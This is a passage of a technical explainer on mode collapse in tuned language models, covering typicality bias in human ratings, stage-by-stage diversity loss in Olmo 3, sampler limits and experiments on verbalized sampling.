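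The scores are also noisy. When Wang and colleagues began collecting HelpSteer2, agreement between annotators on correctness was 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clearer instructions and stricter checks raised it to 0.72, and removing the most disputed answers raised it to 0.79. The original HelpSteer had only one annotator per answer, so some answers with the same correctness score probably differ in correctness. Controlling for quality with such imperfect scores can make log-likelihood look more important than it is.

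Some flaws in the measure could make the bias look smaller than it is. The same annotator scored an answer for both correctness and helpfulness, and one who liked familiar wording may have raised both scores. Matching the pairs on correctness would then remove part of the bias that the regression was meant to find. Annotators with different standards may also have scored answers to the same prompt, which would add noise and tend to make any real preference look weaker.

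The regression shows that among HelpSteer answers with equal correctness scores, the more predictable one tended to get the higher helpfulness score. A preference for familiar text could reasonably explain this, but so could differences in length, clarity or closeness to the source. Adding length and coherence to the regression would show how much of the effect remains.

### How the bias could reduce variety

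Suppose for now that $\alpha$ is a genuine bias. Its effect on a tuned model follows from the exact solution for preference tuning given earlier, in which the probability of an answer is its probability under the starting model times $\exp(r/\beta)$. Substituting Zhang and colleagues' reward gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\exp\left(\frac{\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\beta}\right)$$

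The noise term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The last factor equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$, which combines with the first. Written without the arguments $x$ and $y$, the result is

$$\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}/\beta}$$

with an exponent of $\gamma = 1 + \alpha/\beta$.

Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, and raising probabilities to a power above 1 widens the ratios between them. The effect grows when the bias is stronger or the penalty $\beta$ for diverging from the starting model is weaker.

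Suppose three jokes are equally good and the starting model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Setting $\gamma = 2$ squares these probabilities to 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38. Dividing by this total gives new probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The most likely joke becomes more likely and the other two less likely, although no rater thought it was funnier.

This is the same operation as applying a global temperature of $1/\gamma$, the type of adjustment that selective sampling made to whole texts in the likelihood-trap study. If $\gamma$ is very large, the most likely answer gets almost all the probability, which is mode collapse. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe typicality as a tiebreaker that has the most influence when many answers are equally good, as with jokes and stories, and less when one answer is clearly better.

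At an $\alpha$ of 0.57, being one standard deviation more typical adds about 0.35 Bradley–Terry points to an answer's reward. The reward still favors the less typical answer if it is better by more than that.

### Per-token estimates in a summed formula

In the derivation, $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the log-likelihood summed over the whole answer, but in the regression, Zhang and colleagues divided it by the number of tokens. An $\alpha$ estimated with one quantity therefore can't be used directly in a formula that uses the other.

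The paper never gives a numerical value for $\gamma$. But putting the HelpSteer estimate of 0.57 straight into the formula with $\beta = 0.1$ gives $\gamma = 6.7$, enough to turn almost any favorite into a near-certainty. If raters instead respond to the per-token average, and all the answers have the same length of $n$ tokens, the bias term is $(\alpha/n)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the exponent becomes

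$$\gamma_n = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta n}$$

The paper does not include this correction or the results in the following table, which applies each exponent to the three equally good jokes.

| Assumption | Exponent | First joke | Second joke | Third joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 1 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| Per-token bias, 200 tokens | 1.03 | 50.5% | 29.8% | 19.7% |
| Per-token bias, 20 tokens | 1.29 | 54.7% | 28.4% | 16.9% |
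| α inserted without conversion | 6.7 | 96.6% | 3.2% | 0.2% |

When the units match, the measured bias barely changes how often the model tells each of these jokes, and it is too small to make the model tell the same one every time.

Applying the regression's $\alpha$ to summed log-likelihood would also imply that raters have an implausibly strong preference for short answers. Suppose two equally good answers each have a log-likelihood of −1 nat per token, and one is 100 tokens long and the other 110. Their summed log-likelihoods differ by 10 nats, so an $\alpha$ of 0.57 would give the shorter answer a lead of 5.7 points and a win rate of 99.7 percent. HelpSteer's annotators tended to rate longer answers as slightly more helpful.

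However, the bias can have a large effect even when the exponent is close to 1. The three jokes have similar total probabilities, so their per-token averages are nearly identical, but real answers can differ much more. Suppose a starting model writes in a plain style half the time and an unusual style the other half, and the plain answers are more predictable by 0.6 nats per token, about one standard deviation in the HelpSteer pairs. The plain style then has a reward advantage of about 0.35 points. Dividing by a $\beta$ of 0.1 gives 3.5, and $e^{3.5}$ is about 33, so the even split becomes 97 to 3. With a $\beta$ of 1, it would be only 59 to 41.

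A per-token bias could therefore push a model strongly toward predictable kinds of writing while still allowing many different answers of each kind. This would reduce variety, because there are usually fewer predictable ways to write an answer than unpredictable ones. The bias would explain why answers share a bland style better than it would explain why a model produces the same joke about coffee five times.

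The October 2025 paper and the ICLR submission both combine a per-token regression with a summed derivation without converting between them. The abstract of Zhang and colleagues' ICML 2026 paper still states that typicality bias "plays a central role in mode collapse". The general result that a positive bias sharpens the distribution holds for the summed form in the equation, and for the per-token form if all answers have the same length. If answers vary in length, the per-token exponent also varies, and a single $\gamma$ cannot describe the tuned model.

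### The starting model and other causes

The derivation makes another simplification by using $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for two different things. In the reward, it stands for what raters find typical, which the researchers measure with a base model. In the penalty, it is the model from which tuning starts, which developers have usually already trained to follow instructions. If the two differ, the summed version of the formula becomes

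$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The bias pulls the tuned model toward text that is likely under the base model, which may differ from what the starting model tends to produce. If the starting model has a habit that is rare in ordinary writing, such as opening every reply with praise for the question, the bias could weaken it. Tuning sharpens the starting model's output distribution only where it matches the base model's.

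Zhang and colleagues acknowledge other causes of mode collapse, including limited reward models and loss of variety during instruction training. The KL-regularized objective may also be a cause, as GX-Chen (2026) argues in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*. The HelpSteer regression can't show how much of the lost variety is due to each cause, because it measures ratings of existing answers, not how a model changes during training. A direct test would tune two copies of one model on the same prompts, with the typicality preference removed from one copy's data, and compare how varied their answers are.

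## Where variety is lost in the training of Olmo 3

No known study has run that test, but researchers can check when the variety disappears during training. If raters' preference for typical text is the main cause of mode collapse, a model should lose most of its variety in the stage that trains on preferences, and little before it.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, ran this check on Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from every stage of training. They compared the base model and 12 models trained from it along three lines of training, all with 7 billion parameters.

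The Think line begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the 2.3 million examples, which include step-by-step reasoning. The next stages are DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The Instruct line goes through the same stages with different data. Its 2.2 million fine-tuning examples leave out the reasoning and come from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The six RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

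### Measuring how much 16 answers differ

The researchers used 15 tasks, including summaries, code, math, stories and questions on contested topics. Each model answered every prompt 16 times at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95.

The main measure of diversity is embedding distance. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, $e$, that works like a direction in space, and answers with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two answers is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Diversity is 1 minus the average cosine over all pairs of the $K$ answers:

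$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Sixteen answers make 120 pairs. The measure is crude for some purposes. For example, two coffee jokes with different punch lines may lie close together because both are about coffee.

The Vendi score converts the same cosines into an effective number of different answers. It arranges them in a $K \times K$ table, divides every entry by $K$, and takes the exponential of the entropy of the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

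$$V = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

The Vendi score would be 1 for five copies of the mugging joke and 5 for five unrelated jokes. Three copies of the mugging joke and two copies of an unrelated one give eigenvalues of 0.6 and 0.4, and a score of 1.96. The Vendi score uses the same cosines as embedding distance, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. Of the study's other two measures, one counts distinct word sequences, with a correction for length, and the other estimates how far the answers contradict one another.

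### Losses at each stage

The table gives the change at each stage in percentage points of the base model's embedding distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The average distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The Vendi score, which measures the effective number of different answers, was about 3.4 for 16 answers from the base model and about 1.8 for 16 from either final model.

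The Instruct line's first loss is a net figure because its fine-tuning started from the Think checkpoint that had already lost 62 points, and the new data then restored some of the variety.

The RL-Zero result is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because those models improved much less than the final Think model, and a model that training has hardly changed will keep most of its variety. On GSM8K, the set of school math problems, the RL-Zero models answered 50 to 61 percent correctly on the first try, compared with 56 percent for the base model and 93 percent for the final Think model. In the Instruct line, reinforcement learning did raise accuracy on GSM8K, but it also removed 37 points of diversity there.

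### What is left for raters to explain

During supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the answers it is given. Nobody compares two answers, so a rater's preference for typical text cannot directly affect the training. Yet this stage accounts for essentially all of the Think line's loss of variety. In the Instruct line, DPO accounts for 23 of the 66 points lost.

Even that third is not clearly due to human raters, because Karouzos and colleagues describe no human comparisons in either line's preference data. The pairs come mainly from delta learning, which contrasts an answer from a stronger model with one from a weaker model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the models' technical report, calls the stage "Preference Tuning with Delta Learning". The Instruct line adds pairs that a GPT model judged.

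The results for individual tasks don't fit the typicality explanation well either. Zhang and colleagues expect the bias to matter most when many answers are equally good, as with stories. But the Instruct line's DPO stage removed 9 points on story prompts, or 18 percent of the variety left after fine-tuning, and 53 points on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, or two thirds. Human preference data might produce a different pattern.

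Raters could still matter. The order of the stages affects how much variety each one appears to remove. DPO had little left to remove from the Think line, and it might have removed much more if it had come first. Raters' preferences could also have entered through the teachers. OpenAI had preference-tuned the GPT models that supplied examples for the Instruct line, so their answers may already have been narrow for the reason Zhang and colleagues propose. Fine-tuning on those answers would then pass on the narrowness without any new ratings. The Olmo 3 checkpoints can't show how much of the loss happened this way.

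In other models, each training stage accounts for a different share of the lost variety. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor, which is the exponential of a model's average entropy per token, or roughly the effective number of next tokens to choose from. For story writing with the earlier OLMo 2 models, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor by 42.3 percent at 7 billion parameters, and DPO reduced it by 20.5 percent. At 13 billion parameters, DPO had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6 percent, compared with 14.9 percent for fine-tuning. In a third set of checkpoints, from different developers, fine-tuning lowered the factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or reinforcement learning from a reward model lowered it further to 2.17. Preference tuning therefore reduces variety in several models, but its share of the total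 loss varies too much for one figure to describe it in general.

Preference tuning can reduce variety even without human raters. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) tested five pairs of models on tasks such as naming the color that goes with a word. The preference-tuned models were generally less diverse than their counterparts, even though four of the five were trained on AI feedback. The AI judges may, however, share people's preference for typical text.

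### Fewer wrong answers or fewer kinds of right ones

Some of the lost variety was worth losing. Suppose a base model answers a math question 16 times, gets it right nine times and makes a different mistake each of the other seven times. A better model that gets it right all 16 times will usually give less diverse answers, even if it uses every valid method the base model used.

Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on six tasks with checkable answers. They measured embedding distance over all 16 answers, then over only the correct ones. The part of the drop in distance that remains among correct answers is real narrowing. On IFEval, which tests instructions such as format rules, narrowing made up 83 percent of the drop. It made up 57 to 64 percent for math, 38 percent for MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and under 10 percent for HumanEval, another programming test.

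The exact shares depend on how they are calculated. On MBPP, the study's average distance fell from the base model to the final Think model by 0.202 over all answers and by 0.132 over correct ones, which would make the narrowing 65 percent of the drop. By this method, IFEval still has the highest share and HumanEval the lowest. The correct-only measure covers only prompts with at least two correct answers, so the base model's average leaves out many hard problems that the tuned models' averages include.

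Real narrowing reduces the benefit of a common way to improve accuracy, which is to ask a model the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. With 16 tries on GSM8K, this voting raised the base model's accuracy from 56 to 80 percent, because its mistakes were scattered and its correct answers agreed. The final Think model gained only 0.4 points, but it had little room to improve. On harder algebra problems, where two models had the same accuracy of about 49 percent, the one with twice the diversity among its correct answers gained 15 points from voting and the other gained 7.

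None of this separation is possible for stories, which have no answer key.

### Better stories that resemble one another

On the story prompts, the base model's 16 stories had a Vendi score of 6.9, equivalent to 6.9 completely different stories and the highest of any task. Both final models scored 2.6, and their embedding distance was about 63 percent lower than the base model's. Yet when GPT-4.1 mini compared single stories, it preferred each final model's story to the base model's 97 percent of the time. How far such model judges can be trusted is a separate question. The RL-Zero models had about as much variety as the base model and won about half of their comparisons.

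The judge compared one story from each model, so, like Hashimoto and colleagues' raters, it could not penalize a model for repeating itself across stories.

The 63 percent probably overstates how much good variety disappeared. Distinct word sequences became more common after tuning, with the Think line's score rising from 0.23 to 0.80, possibly because the base model repeats itself within a story at this low temperature, as GPT-2 did under mode-seeking decoding. If each broken story loops on a different phrase, the set will look diverse without containing many good stories. The tuned models' stories also still contradicted one another about events, and in the Think line they did so almost as much as the base model's. Their plots may therefore vary more than the embedding distance suggests.

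Most of the improvement came before preference tuning. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the Instruct model won 93 percent of its comparisons with the base model and had lost 49 points of diversity. The last two stages added four points to the win rate and removed another 13 points of diversity.

### Other causes of mode collapse

The typicality explanation starts from a flaw in the ratings. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that tuning would suppress minority preferences even with a perfect reward model. Their standard is that a model should give each answer as often as people prefer it. With two possible answers and a penalty weight $\beta$ of 1, the tuned model gives the first one with probability

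$$p_{\text{tuned}} = \frac{p_{\text{start}}\,p_{\text{people}}}{p_{\text{start}}\,p_{\text{people}} + (1-p_{\text{start}})(1-p_{\text{people}})}$$

Suppose 70 percent of people prefer tea to coffee, and the starting model suggests tea 90 percent of the time. The tuned model suggests tea 95 percent of the time, since (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) is about 0.95. It would match people's preferences only if the starting model had suggested each drink equally often. In the researchers' tests with Llama 2 7B, the starting model usually gave one of two random answers nearly all the probability. They suspect this happened because the answers differed in length.

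Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. The KL penalty carries the existing imbalance over into the tuned model and combines it with the majority's preference. Their remedy replaces most of the penalty with a reward for entropy, and at $\beta = 1$ it brought Llama 2 7B about 29 percent closer to the reward model's preferences. Matching those preferences makes sense for questions about opinions or drinks, but not for arithmetic.

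GX-Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the target distribution of KL-regularized training, which has a single peak under common settings. By the exact solution given earlier, slight differences in reward can produce such a peak when $\beta$ is small, whether they come from typicality bias, real quality or noise in the reward model.

Two other papers identify causes of lost variety in training itself. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. This fits Franca and Tong's proof that repeating one top-scoring text maximizes any average score. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that only mark answers right or wrong. Ideally, training would remove the wrong answers and leave the right ones in their original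 proportions. A real network may be unable to represent that distribution, and the most accurate distributions it can represent tend to concentrate on a few valid answers. A small $\beta$ pushes training toward these concentrated distributions.

These theories could help explain losses in DPO or reinforcement learning, but supervised fine-tuning has no reward and no KL penalty. (Olmo 3's reinforcement learning had no KL penalty either.) Like the typicality explanation, they therefore have difficulty explaining why the Think line lost its variety during supervised fine-tuning.

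Narrow teacher data fits the timing better. A model that imitates two similar teachers will learn their limited range of answers. In the Instruct line, retraining the narrowed Think checkpoint on examples from more sources recovered a median of 40 percent of the lost diversity. But the new data also left out the reasoning and added other kinds of task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers. The two lines also finished with nearly the same diversity, which suggests that broader examples delayed the loss more than they prevented it.

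### Fine-tuning in the other direction

If narrow examples are to blame, fine-tuning on varied ones should be able to increase diversity. Skobelev, Fithian and Han tested this in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), using answers from three large opinion surveys. They measured how often two independent answers to the same question match, then divided the model's rate by the human rate. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as people, and a higher ratio means it is less varied. For example, if people split evenly between two options, their answers match half the time. A model that picks one of those options 90 percent of the time matches itself 82 percent of the time, so its ratio is 1.64.

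Three of the four instruction-tuned models started with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 human answers, all four models had median ratios within 10 percent of 1 on every survey. Fine-tuning on fewer answers could move the ratio further from 1. For the model that started closest to the human level, the median ratio rose to 2.22 on one survey before falling back toward 1.

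On programming problems, two models initially wrote more varied programs than people had submitted, and two wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning on the human programs moved all four toward the human level of variety.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the difference between the two match rates can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. A model that imitates its data closely enough must therefore copy the variety too. For a survey answer, a divergence of 0.01 limits the difference to 0.1. The guarantee is much weaker for long text, because the divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.01 per token, a 100-token answer has a divergence of 1, so the bound is also 1, and two rates can never differ by more than that anyway.

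The same amount of data therefore might not restore variety in stories. But the experiments show that supervised fine-tuning doesn't inherently narrow a model, so Olmo 3's early losses of variety more likely came from the content of its training examples than from the method.

### Why sampler settings recover so little

Raising the temperature does not easily restore the variety, because a sampler can only work with the model's probabilities, and after tuning these are concentrated on a few options. Yang and colleagues found that tuned models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families typically had branching factors two to five times lower than their base versions. At the start of an answer, the factor could fall from 12 to 1.2.

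Suppose a tuned model gives one opening word a 97 percent chance and three others 1 percent each, for a branching factor of about 1.2. Top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps only the most likely word. Raising the temperature to 1.5 lowers that word's chance to 88 percent and raises each of the others to about 4 percent. If two of the others would begin good, unusual answers and the third is a mistake, the higher temperature raises the chance of the mistake as much as that of each good word. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec et al., 2025) similarly concludes from an analysis of a simplified case that lowering the temperature can improve quality, but raising it often fails to make a model cover more of the good answers unless the model was trained for coverage.

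Sampler settings still affect tuned models. Yang and colleagues compared cautious sampling (temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9) with unadjusted sampling on science and math questions. Without the adjustments, accuracy fell from 78.5 to 75.9 percent for the tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and from 78.0 to 63.5 percent for its base version. The paper says tuned models typically vary by less than 10 percent, but a tuned 8-billion-parameter model lost a fifth of its accuracy, falling from 63.0 to 50.5 percent. Because these figures measure accuracy, they are only indirect evidence of how much variety a sampler can add.

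Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when the model is used can't fix the loss of variety on their own. They tested the effect of temperature only on the base model, whose embedding distance was 11 percent lower at the study's settings than at the model's recommended ones. That difference is small compared with a 62-point loss, but the test doesn't show how a higher temperature would affect the tuned models.

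They also made the Think models answer without reasoning first, and report that this recovered no diversity. But their table shows higher diversity for summaries. The final model's embedding distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323 on Reddit posts and rose sharply on both sets of news articles. The summaries also got much worse, so the extra variety may come largely from bad summaries. Diversity changed little on most other tasks.

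Changing the training can work better than changing the sampler. In *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on tasks such as online shopping. Their method gives each successful action a target share of the probability, whereas ordinary DPO requires a winner in every pair. The model completed more tasks, and in more distinct ways, than models that relied on more varied decoding.

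A tuned model's low branching factor also depends partly on the preceding text, which a user can change through the prompt. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a model's output with random tokens, the branching factor rose sharply in both base and tuned models, then fell again as the model continued writing. A few words from a tuned model, mostly near the start of an answer, were also enough to narrow a base model's choices.

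## Asking a model for several answers with probabilities

Users can also ask a model for several answers at once. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias as a cause of mode collapse, tested a method of this kind that they call verbalized sampling. For example, the prompt asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of "Tell me a joke about coffee". If a tuned model then writes more varied text that scores just as well, that would show that variety and high ratings don't have to conflict.

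The full prompt tells the model to sample at random from the full distribution. To get more unusual answers, a user can instead ask for responses that each have a probability below 0.10. One variant has the model reason step by step before it writes the answers, and another collects them in batches over several conversation turns.

A model asked for coffee jokes in this way wrote five different ones, with stated probabilities from 0.06 to 0.15. It gave 0.12 to "Espresso may not solve all your problems, but it's a good shot". These numbers are at best rough weights for kinds of joke. They can't be the probabilities of the exact wordings under a base model, because a 15-token joke at a perplexity of 12 has a probability of about 1 in 15 quadrillion.

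### One answer, a list and a distribution

The argument for the method is that a model's most likely reply depends on what the user requests. Suppose a base model tells joke A 50 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 20 percent, and tuning then makes it always give its single most likely reply to any prompt. If a user asks for one joke, the tuned model always tells A. If the user asks for a list, it always writes the same list of all three, and picking from it at random gives each joke a third of the time. If the user asks for a distribution, it can write the three jokes with the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and picking according to those probabilities reproduces the base model's proportions.

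In general, if the model writes the number $p_i$ next to answer $y_i$, the user ends up with answer $y$ with probability

$$P(y) = \sum_i p_i\,\mathbf{1}[y_i = y]$$

Drawing one answer from the reply using the stated probabilities $p_i$ matches sampling from the base model when every $p_i$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$ and the reply covers every possible answer. If each $p_i$ is off by at most $\varepsilon$, so is each answer's chance of being drawn.

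The proof assumes full collapse, meaning the model gives one fixed reply to each prompt. Real models don't collapse that far. If they did, six requests for five jokes would return the same five jokes each time. The proof also assumes that the stated probabilities are accurate. It shows that a reply could contain the base model's distribution, but not that a tuned model will write such a reply. According to the review of earlier work in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), language models often overstate their confidence. Asking for a distribution over answers made the stated probabilities more accurate on several sets of questions, but less accurate for a small Qwen3 model on olympiad math.

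### Poems, stories and jokes

Zhang and colleagues tested nine models on poems and stories and ten on jokes, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each task had 100 prompts, and every method produced 30 answers per prompt at temperature 0.7. This took 30 calls with direct prompting and six when each call asked for five answers.

The researchers measured diversity by embedding distance, as in the Olmo 3 study, but on a scale from 0 to 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the quality of individual texts. Its instructions for poems and stories listed ten criteria, starting with "Surprising and Creative". For jokes, it scored relevance, use of a comedic device and humor.

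| Request | Poems: diversity | Poems: quality | Stories: diversity | Stories: quality | Jokes: diversity | Jokes: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 61.9 | 22.2 | 59.3 | 30.0 | 84.0 |
| One answer, then "another" | 14.9 | 63.0 | 26.0 | 60.3 | 57.6 | 84.2 |
| List of five | 18.3 | 61.2 | 29.6 | 56.9 | 58.8 | 82.8 |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 | 61.0 | 34.7 | 56.5 | 62.5 | 82.8 |
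| Reasoning, then five with probabilities | 25.8 | 64.7 | 38.2 | 57.4 | 62.9 | 83.0 |
| Batches with probabilities over several turns | 23.2 | 66.4 | 36.0 | 59.0 | 62.8 | 81.7 |

Basic verbalized sampling raised diversity to 1.9 times the level of direct prompting for poems, 1.6 times for stories and 2.1 times for jokes. But asking for a list of five answers without probabilities produced 66, 59 and 89 percent of those gains. The experiments kept every answer from each call, so the stated probabilities didn't affect which texts were selected. The further gain from asking for probabilities must come from how the request changes what the model writes, an effect the proof doesn't cover.

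The basic method lowered quality by 0.9 points for poems, 2.8 for stories and 1.2 for jokes. Plain lists lowered it by nearly as much, so the drop seems to come mostly from writing several pieces in one reply. For poems, the two more elaborate variants improved both quality and diversity, although reasoning before writing a single poem also raised the quality score to 63.4.

More varied output therefore doesn't have to score worse, at least with this judge. But the judge was a model instructed to reward surprise, and people without such instructions might respond differently. Some of the texts were clearly less conventional than others. Direct prompting produced two stories that began with an old bear ambling through the morning mist, while verbalized sampling produced one about a bear who works as a tax accountant in Seattle. However, Zhang and colleagues don't report how likely each text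 was under a base model, so it's impossible to tell from the scores how the judge responded to typicality itself.

Two other tests didn't depend on anyone's taste. On 300 factual questions, the model's first or most probable answer was correct 32.9 percent of the time with verbalized sampling and 31.0 percent with direct prompting. The researchers also had models write 1,000 competition math problems with each method, then fine-tuned small Qwen models on them. Average accuracy on three math benchmarks was 32.8 percent before fine-tuning. It fell to 30.6 percent after training on problems from direct prompting, but rose to 34.3 percent with those from lists and 36.1 percent with those from verbalized sampling. This result comes closer to measuring the value of a varied set than any score for single texts does.

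### Weaker models

Some models had large losses that the averages don't show. With the basic method, Llama 3.1 70B lost 7.2 quality points on poems, 6.0 on stories and 7.9 on jokes. GPT-4.1 Mini lost 4.6, 6.7 and 0.7. Zhang and colleagues suggest that less capable models struggle to write several answers, estimate probabilities and follow a format at once. But capability doesn't fully explain the differences, since the full GPT-4.1 lost about 5 points on both poems and stories, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 9 on poems.

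The paper also reports that larger models gain 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. This claim comes from the poem task, where the researchers compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the basic prompt, Pro gained 14.8 points and Flash 6.2, but GPT-4.1 gained less than Mini (4.6 against 6.4). On stories and jokes, the smaller model in each pair gained slightly more. The claimed trend depends heavily on one pair of models and one task.

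### The human study

Human raters judged only diversity. Zhang and colleagues recruited 90 native English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and assigned 30 to each task. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the poems, DeepSeek-R1 the stories and Qwen3-235B the jokes. For each of ten topics, the researchers drew three responses per method and paired them up, which made 30 pairs per method.

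Participants read pairs of texts produced by the same method and rated how different the two were, from 1 for "Very Similar" to 4 for "Very Dissimilar". They compared rhythm and imagery in poems, plots in stories, and setups and punchlines in jokes. They saw only the first two stanzas of each poem, to save reading time.

| Task | One answer | List | Verbalized sampling | Agreement (Gwet's AC1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
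| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 | 0.54 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 | 0.87 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 | 0.86 |

Three people independently rated the pairs from two topics per task, and the agreement scores, where 1 is perfect, are based on those ratings. One person rated each remaining pair. Krippendorff's alpha, a second measure of agreement, was lower, at 0.46 for poems, 0.71 for stories and 0.81 for jokes.

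The paper's introduction reports a 25.7 percent improvement in "human evaluation scores", which readers could easily mistake for a gain in quality. The figure matches the rise in rated diversity for poems, from 1.90 to 2.39 (25.8 percent when calculated from these rounded averages). Rated diversity rose 12 percent for stories and 64 percent for jokes. Percentages are also awkward for a scale that starts at 1. The poem gain is about half a point on a scale that spans three points.

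People noticed the extra variety, which supports the embedding results. The advantage over a plain list is less certain. It was at most 0.32, and if ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two averages of 30 pairs has a standard error of about 0.26. The study didn't measure whether people liked the more varied texts as much as the others.

### Recovering the base model's variety

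Zhang and colleagues tested the method at different stages of training using Tülu 3, a family of open models built on Llama 3.1 70B. The base model's poems had a diversity score of 45.4. With direct prompting, the score was 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed around 30 throughout. After DPO, verbalized sampling kept 66.8 percent of the base model's diversity, compared with 23.8 percent for direct prompting.

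The 66.8 percent is a ratio of two embedding scores for one task and one family of models. It doesn't mean the tuned model wrote two thirds of the poems the base model would have written. Some of the base model's variety may have come from off-topic poems.

The researchers used US states to test more directly whether stated probabilities match what a model learned in pretraining. They asked Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 for every possible answer to "Name a US state", with probabilities, and averaged the probabilities over ten trials. They then compared these averages with how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a collection of about 900 million web documents. The KL divergence between the two distributions was 0.12 for Claude and 0.13 for GPT-4.1, where 0 is a perfect match. For a plain list, which weights all the states equally, it was 0.44.

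With direct prompting, Claude answered "California" in about 95 percent of 500 runs, which gave a divergence of 16.16. The exact size of the divergence means little because most states never appeared. A zero would make it infinite, so the result depends on the small value substituted for zero.

The drop from 0.44 to 0.12 is the best evidence that the stated probabilities carry information. But the reference is only a rough guide to how a base model would answer. Counts of "New York" and "Washington" include the cities, and Washington ranks third, ahead of Texas. Nobody asked a base model the question. The tuned models may also have used general knowledge of which states are large or well known. The task also differs from asking for five jokes about coffee, because a list can include all 50 states but not every possible joke.

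### Changing the number of answers and the sampler

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of poems per call from 1 to 20. Requesting more poems per call increased diversity and somewhat lowered quality with each method, but verbalized sampling gave the best balance of the two. It also kept its advantage over direct and list prompting at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4, so users can combine it with a higher temperature. Both quality and diversity rose as the top-p threshold increased from 0.7 to about 0.95.

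The min-p results are harder to explain. On Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 70B, the paper reports that raising the min-p cutoff from 0 to 0.1 increased diversity and slightly reduced quality. At a fixed temperature, a higher cutoff should do the opposite, so the changes may be noise.

Quality scores also shifted between experiments. Gemini 2.5 Flash's directly prompted poems scored 55.4 in the main test but around 63 or 64 in the temperature test. That gap is larger than most of the differences between methods, so comparisons within one experiment are safer.

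The researchers tried seven wordings of the request for probabilities, including "confidence", "percentage" and "perplexity". All of them increased diversity, and none was clearly better than the others. This fits the idea that asking for numbers works partly by prompting the model to spread out its answers, and that the model doesn't need to calculate the numbers accurately.

### Independent tests

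Several later studies used this method or a similar one, and the most direct comparison among them found little benefit from probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked Llama 8B and GPT-4o simple questions with many correct answers and measured the share of those answers each model produced. With up to 100 answers, adding probabilities to a plain request for all answers changed coverage as follows.

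| Model and position of the instructions | Plain request | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, in the user's prompt | 92.4% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o, in the user's prompt | 92.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama 8B, in the system prompt | 83.0% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4o, in the system prompt | 76.3% | 77.6% |

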